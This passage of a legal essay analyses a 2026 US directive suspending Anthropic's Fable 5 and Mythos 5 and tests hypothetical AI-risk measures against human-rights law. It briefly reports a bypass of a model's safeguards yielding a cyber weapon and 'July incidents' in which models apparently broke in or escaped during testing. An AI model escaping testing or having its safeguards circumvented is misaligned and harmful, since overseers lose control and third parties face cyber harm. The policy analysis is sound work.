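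Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the order's two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item.

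Both grounds were real law, but the department used them in a new way. It had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked that power. A regulation about military intelligence in particular countries is also an odd basis for a rule covering every foreigner.

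Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the order or its reasons. Reuters obtained the letter, and according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), it cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models.

The two sides gave different accounts of what prompted the directive. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, described a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards that yielded a working cyber weapon. Sacks said officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow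 technique. It said it had seen the technique find a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other companies' models could find them without any bypass.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. It argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It had few other arguments available because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the statute under which American courts normally review agency actions.

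The department began easing the controls before a court could rule. On 26 June it allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, DW reports, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation was too vague for a judge to test. He said officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

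American courts do not apply the Covenant directly. The United States has also not joined the Optional Protocol, so no human rights body is likely to hear a complaint about the order. The table shows how the order would probably fare under the Covenant's necessity test.

| Requirement | What the government did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Tried to keep hacking tools from foreign military intelligence | Yes |
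| Clear and accessible law | Applied a published statute in a new way, by private letter | Doubtful |
| Evidence and reasons | Published no assessment of the danger | No, on the public record |
| Suitability | Restricted two models, though others allegedly had the same abilities | Partly |
| No milder measure | Exempted trusted partners only after two weeks | Probably not |
| Limited duration | Lifted the controls after 18 days | Yes, in practice |
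| Effective remedy | Left customers able to sue on narrow grounds | Doubtful |

The Siracusa Principles, circulated by the United Nations Economic and Social Council, require restrictions to be based on a law of general application that is clear and accessible to everyone (Principles 15 and 17). The 2018 Act meets this description, but no developer could have learned from it which abilities would lead the government to withdraw a model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order because no such review was required. He also said that the government makes its own assessments of the risks of such models, S&P Global (2026) reports. If a good assessment exists, showing it to a judge in closed session would answer much of the objection about evidence.

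Like the Belmarsh detentions, the order relied on nationality. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and most of the foreigners who lost access had no connection with military intelligence. The withdrawal also interrupted safety work. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had been evaluating the models when it lost access.

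The government took a milder measure with OpenAI in the same month, asking it to release its new model only to vetted partners at first. Sacks's account implies that officials had also tried persuasion with Anthropic, so this part of the test depends on facts that the two sides dispute. The government's best defence is that it acted crudely in a hurry and then corrected itself within three weeks, which would justify the first few days better than the rest of that period.

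American judges can examine security claims when the law lets them. In a separate dispute over a decision to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's supporting record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### One state and five measures

Suppose a European state hosts several leading AI developers. It has joined the Covenant and the European Convention and has not derogated from either. After a serious incident, its parliament orders five measures: licensing with pre-release tests, a 12-month cap on the computing power used to train models, a ban on publishing certain research and model weights, monitoring of chips and researchers' communications, and travel bans or preventive detention for some researchers.

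The Covenant protects only individuals, so a researcher or a user can complain under it but an AI company cannot. The European Convention also protects companies, and its First Protocol protects property, which the Covenant leaves out. Freedom of scientific research is most clearly protected by another treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Its Article 15 obliges states to respect this freedom, and its Article 4 allows limits set by law to promote the general welfare.

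| Measure | Main rights, and who holds them | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and tests | Property, expression (companies); research (individuals) | Lawful with published criteria and court review | Precedent on licensing, inference on AI |
| Cap on training compute | Property (companies); research (individuals) | Uncertain | Inference |
| Ban on publishing research | Expression, research (authors, publishers, readers) | Unlawful for a whole field, possibly lawful for specific details | Precedent |
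| Ban on releasing weights | Expression, property (companies); research (individuals) | Lawful for models that tests show to be dangerous | Inference |
| Monitoring of chips | Property, business privacy (companies) | Lawful | Inference |
| Monitoring of communications | Privacy, expression (individuals and companies) | Lawful only against specific suspects | Precedent |
| Travel bans | Movement (individuals) | Unlawful as a general rule | Precedent |
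| Preventive detention | Liberty (individuals) | Unlawful | Precedent |

Only detention would need a derogation. The state can defend everything else, if at all, under the ordinary limitation clauses.

### Licensing and pre-release tests

Governments license aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and courts rarely object in principle. In *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights treated the economic interests connected with a restaurant's alcohol licence as property, but accepted that the authorities could withdraw the licence in the public interest. A developer that loses a market because its model failed a safety test would have a weaker claim than the restaurant, since the possible harm is much greater.

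Restrictions on advanced AI can also limit freedom of expression. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) argues that the international right covers people who seek and receive the output of AI systems, so governments must justify restricting that output. A licence that depended on whether a model helps people build biological weapons would probably pass the tests, but one that depended on the political opinions in a model's output would fail.

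The July incidents show a gap in licensing schemes that apply only to release. The break-ins happened during a test, and OpenAI attributed them mainly to a research model that it used only internally, so a licence to sell the model would have come too late. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses the American system for nuclear reactors, under which a company needs one permit to build and another to operate. A similar scheme for AI could require secure testing facilities before training begins and a second approval before release.

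Licensing works fairly well even if other countries do not require it. The state can require a licence for any model offered to its residents, wherever the developer trained it. The state cannot do much about a foreign model whose files anyone can download, but a measure does not have to remove the whole danger to be suitable.

Developers will propose voluntary testing as a less restrictive alternative. The United States has chosen this approach, at least formally. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the executive order of June 2026 rules out "mandatory governmental licensing" but creates a government benchmark that could detect when a model has become dangerous. Voluntary testing fails when the company with the most dangerous model refuses to take part, so the state could argue convincingly that it is less effective than a mandatory restriction.

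Mark and Scher list four safeguards that American law requires when people need a licence to speak: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A European court would expect much the same. Secret criteria would be a serious defect. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the American government reportedly completed its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. When companies risk government action for ignoring a framework, it works much like a licence, so it should meet the same standards.

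### A one-year cap on training compute

A cap on training compute limits how much computation a developer may use to train one model. It mainly affects how companies use their property. An individual researcher could complain under the treaty on economic, social and cultural rights that the state has stopped an experiment, but would struggle to show that training a model is expression under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

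The objection that other countries will continue is much stronger against the cap than against licensing. Suppose that five countries each do a fifth of the world's most advanced training and the danger is proportional to the total. If one of them stopped, the danger would fall by 20 per cent for a year. If its companies moved half the work abroad, the reduction would be 10 per cent. If a foreign developer was going to build the first dangerous system on the same date anyway, there might be no reduction.

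Judges rejected a similar objection in the climate cases, where states could not excuse themselves by pointing to everyone else's emissions. Those cases help the state less than they seem to, because an emissions cut in one country usually leaves less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, whereas a pause in AI development in one country may just let a less careful developer take the lead. A court would be more likely to uphold the cap if the state hosted most of the leading developers or if other governments had agreed to impose the same limit.

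The state also has to explain why licensing, which it is introducing at the same time, is not enough. It can reasonably point to the July incidents. If models can escape while developers are testing them, and nobody yet knows how to test them safely, a pause in training larger ones could prevent harm that developers would otherwise discover only during testing. This argument supports a cap above a high threshold, but not one that also stops a university from training a small model to study proteins.

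The result becomes hard to predict at the balancing stage. Under Alexy's formula, if the competing principles have equal abstract weight, a moderate restriction to avert a serious danger needs at least plausible evidence. The observed escapes make some kind of serious accident plausible, which is probably enough to justify a narrow cap, but the evidence for extinction specifically is weaker.

A 12-month limit counts in the state's favour if the state uses the time to gather evidence. A year without a disaster would reveal little about whether the cap worked. The state should therefore say at the start what it intends to learn, for example whether independent testers can build an environment that current models cannot escape, and what result would lead it to lift the cap. Otherwise parliament will have no better basis for a decision at the end of the year than it had at the start. No court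 has reviewed such a cap, so this analysis is inference.

### Bans on publishing research

A ban on publishing research restricts the researchers, the companies or journals that would publish their work, and everyone who wants to read it. Under Article 19 of the Covenant, the state could rely on national security to suppress a paper that would help someone attack a power grid, but it would struggle to find a ground for suppressing research that might lead to an accident. Article 10 of the European Convention is easier to satisfy because it also lists public safety as a ground.

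Secrecy has sometimes worked. Mark and Scher recount that the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues began withholding nuclear research in 1940. One unpublished result indicated that graphite would be an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But Szilard's group was small and withheld its papers voluntarily, whereas AI researchers work in many countries and several groups often pursue the same idea.

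In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights considered injunctions that stopped newspapers from printing extracts from a former spy's memoirs. It held that the Convention does not forbid such bans but that they call for the most careful scrutiny. It accepted the injunctions for the period before the book came out in the United States, but found that keeping them in place afterward was a violation, because the information was no longer secret. A state that banned the publication of an AI paper would face the same problem as soon as a foreign group published the method.

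American law is stricter. To stop publication in advance, the government must show that publishing will cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to suppress the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A federal court did stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar material. Mark and Scher conclude that no clear precedent allows such a ban for a speculative risk, even an existential one. They observed in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI. The July incidents weaken that point only slightly, because hydrogen bombs had already exploded when the court ruled against *The Progressive*.

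A narrow rule would have a better chance of passing these tests in Europe. The state could require researchers to withhold specific details, such as working code for bypassing a safeguard, until developers have had time to repair it. A judge could check whether the details were dangerous and whether anyone else had published them. A ban on all research into more efficient training would almost certainly fail, because it would restrict far more people and depend on a much longer chain of predictions.

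### Model weights as expression

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards. A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, so punishing the developer later would not undo the damage. The case for banning publication in advance is therefore stronger for weights than for most other material.

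American scholars disagree about whether a ban on releasing model weights restricts speech at all. The debate began with Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program in the 1990s. A federal appeal court held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is expression because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas. The court did not extend this to object code, the version that machines run. It later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling is not legally binding, though it remains influential.

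Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares weights to object code. An engineer can read the program that trains a model, but cannot interpret the billions of numbers that make up its weights without running them or analysing them by computer. He also rejects the idea that anything people can learn from is speech. A padlock is not speech just because, as the legal scholar Orin Kerr had pointed out, taking it apart is a good way to learn how it works.

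Mark and Scher agree that American law probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also classifies the release of weights as conduct rather than speech. This seems right for most releases, but scientists who study how models work need access to weights. Even if releasing weights is not speech, a complete ban on it would restrict their research.

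*Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, however, argues that American law should protect a model's output because users have a right to listen and to create their own speech. In *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), Salib replies that output belongs in less protected categories. If Volokh, Lemley and Henderson are right, a ban on weights could indirectly infringe users' rights by making a model unavailable. Rozenshtein accepts this possibility but notes that most people use models over the internet and don't need the weights.

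TechFreedom's *AI outputs are protected by the First Amendment* argues that most current proposals to regulate output, such as bans on AI companions for children and on AI-provided expert advice, would fail strict scrutiny. A rule about model weights that help people make biological weapons serves a more compelling interest. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution without proof that an attack was imminent. They expect courts to accept the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons more readily than the risk of losing control of AI.

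The classification would probably matter less in Europe. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression protected a company that wanted to receive television broadcasts with a satellite dish, because the right covers the means of communication as well as the content. A court following this approach would probably assume the ban restricts expression and go straight to whether the state can justify it.

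The state would then have to consider partial openness. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that AI openness is not "all or nothing", because a developer can decide separately about each component of a system. It could publish its training code and test results, let approved researchers study the weights on a secure computer, and let everyone else use the model over the internet. These options make a ban on all weights unnecessary, and a ban on the most dangerous weights easier to defend, since people would keep most of what they value. The result would depend on tests of each model, and on whether comparable weights were already available from another country.

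### Monitoring chips and messages

Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, so a state can learn a lot by requiring companies to register their chips and report their largest training runs. This burdens companies, which have some privacy in their business premises and correspondence under the European Convention, but it reveals very little about any individual. Inspectors should protect trade secrets, and the law should stop them from using the data for other purposes, such as tax investigations. With those safeguards, the measure would probably pass the tests even on fairly weak evidence. It would still be useful if other countries kept training such models, because any agreement to limit training would need a way to check compliance.

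Reading researchers' messages is a much more serious interference. It affects their privacy, their families and friends, and their freedom to discuss ideas. A general fear of what AI research may lead to would not amount to the specific danger that the German ruling on terrorist sleepers required.

In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept international communications in bulk, but only with safeguards that include independent authorisation from the outset. It found that the British system fell short. The ruling concerned the search for unknown threats in large volumes of foreign traffic. A state that already knows who its AI researchers are has a less intrusive option than bulk interception, because it can apply for warrants against the few it has reason to suspect.

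Monitoring could also make people less safe. Türk's warning relied on industry insiders, and a researcher who believes the government is reading every message may hesitate to tell a journalist or regulator that an employer has hidden an accident. The state would do better to protect people who report dangers. If it has evidence that an employee is passing stolen weights to a criminal group, a judge can authorise surveillance of that employee.

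### Travel bans and detention

The state might fear that its researchers will take their knowledge to a country with no restrictions. Article 12 of the Covenant protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, though states may limit it on grounds that include national security. The Human Rights Committee wrote in its general comment on freedom of movement that a restriction fails the test of necessity if, for example, it stops someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets.

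The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Russia had refused a passport to a former employee of a rocket design office who wanted to visit his sick father in Germany. The Court found a violation, partly because a person who wants to reveal secrets can do so without leaving the country. An AI researcher could likewise share secrets over the internet, so a travel ban would prevent holidays and family visits more reliably than it would prevent the transfer of knowledge.

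A contract or law that penalized researchers for disclosing specific secrets would be milder than a travel ban. Courts might accept a short travel ban on someone charged with stealing model weights, if a judge reviewed it regularly. A ban on only foreign researchers would have the same weakness as the Belmarsh detentions unless the state could show that citizens posed less of a risk.

Preventive detention would fail most clearly. Article 5 of the European Convention lists all the permitted grounds for detention, and the ability to build a dangerous machine is not one of them. It allows detention to prevent a crime, but in *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018) the Court limited this to a concrete and specific offence. The Court upheld the detention of football supporters for about eight hours to prevent a fight, and indicated that such detention should generally last hours rather than days. A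 researcher whose work might contribute to a disaster years later would not meet the Court's requirement, because the researcher is not about to commit a specific offence.

Derogation would not justify the measure on present evidence, because the state could not prove an emergency. Even in a real emergency, the state would have to explain why it needed to detain researchers when it could shut down their computers instead. Principle 70 of the Siracusa Principles rules out indefinite detention and would require an independent tribunal to review each case periodically. If a researcher tried to release a model to cause deaths, the police could arrest them under ordinary criminal law and bring the case promptly before a judge.
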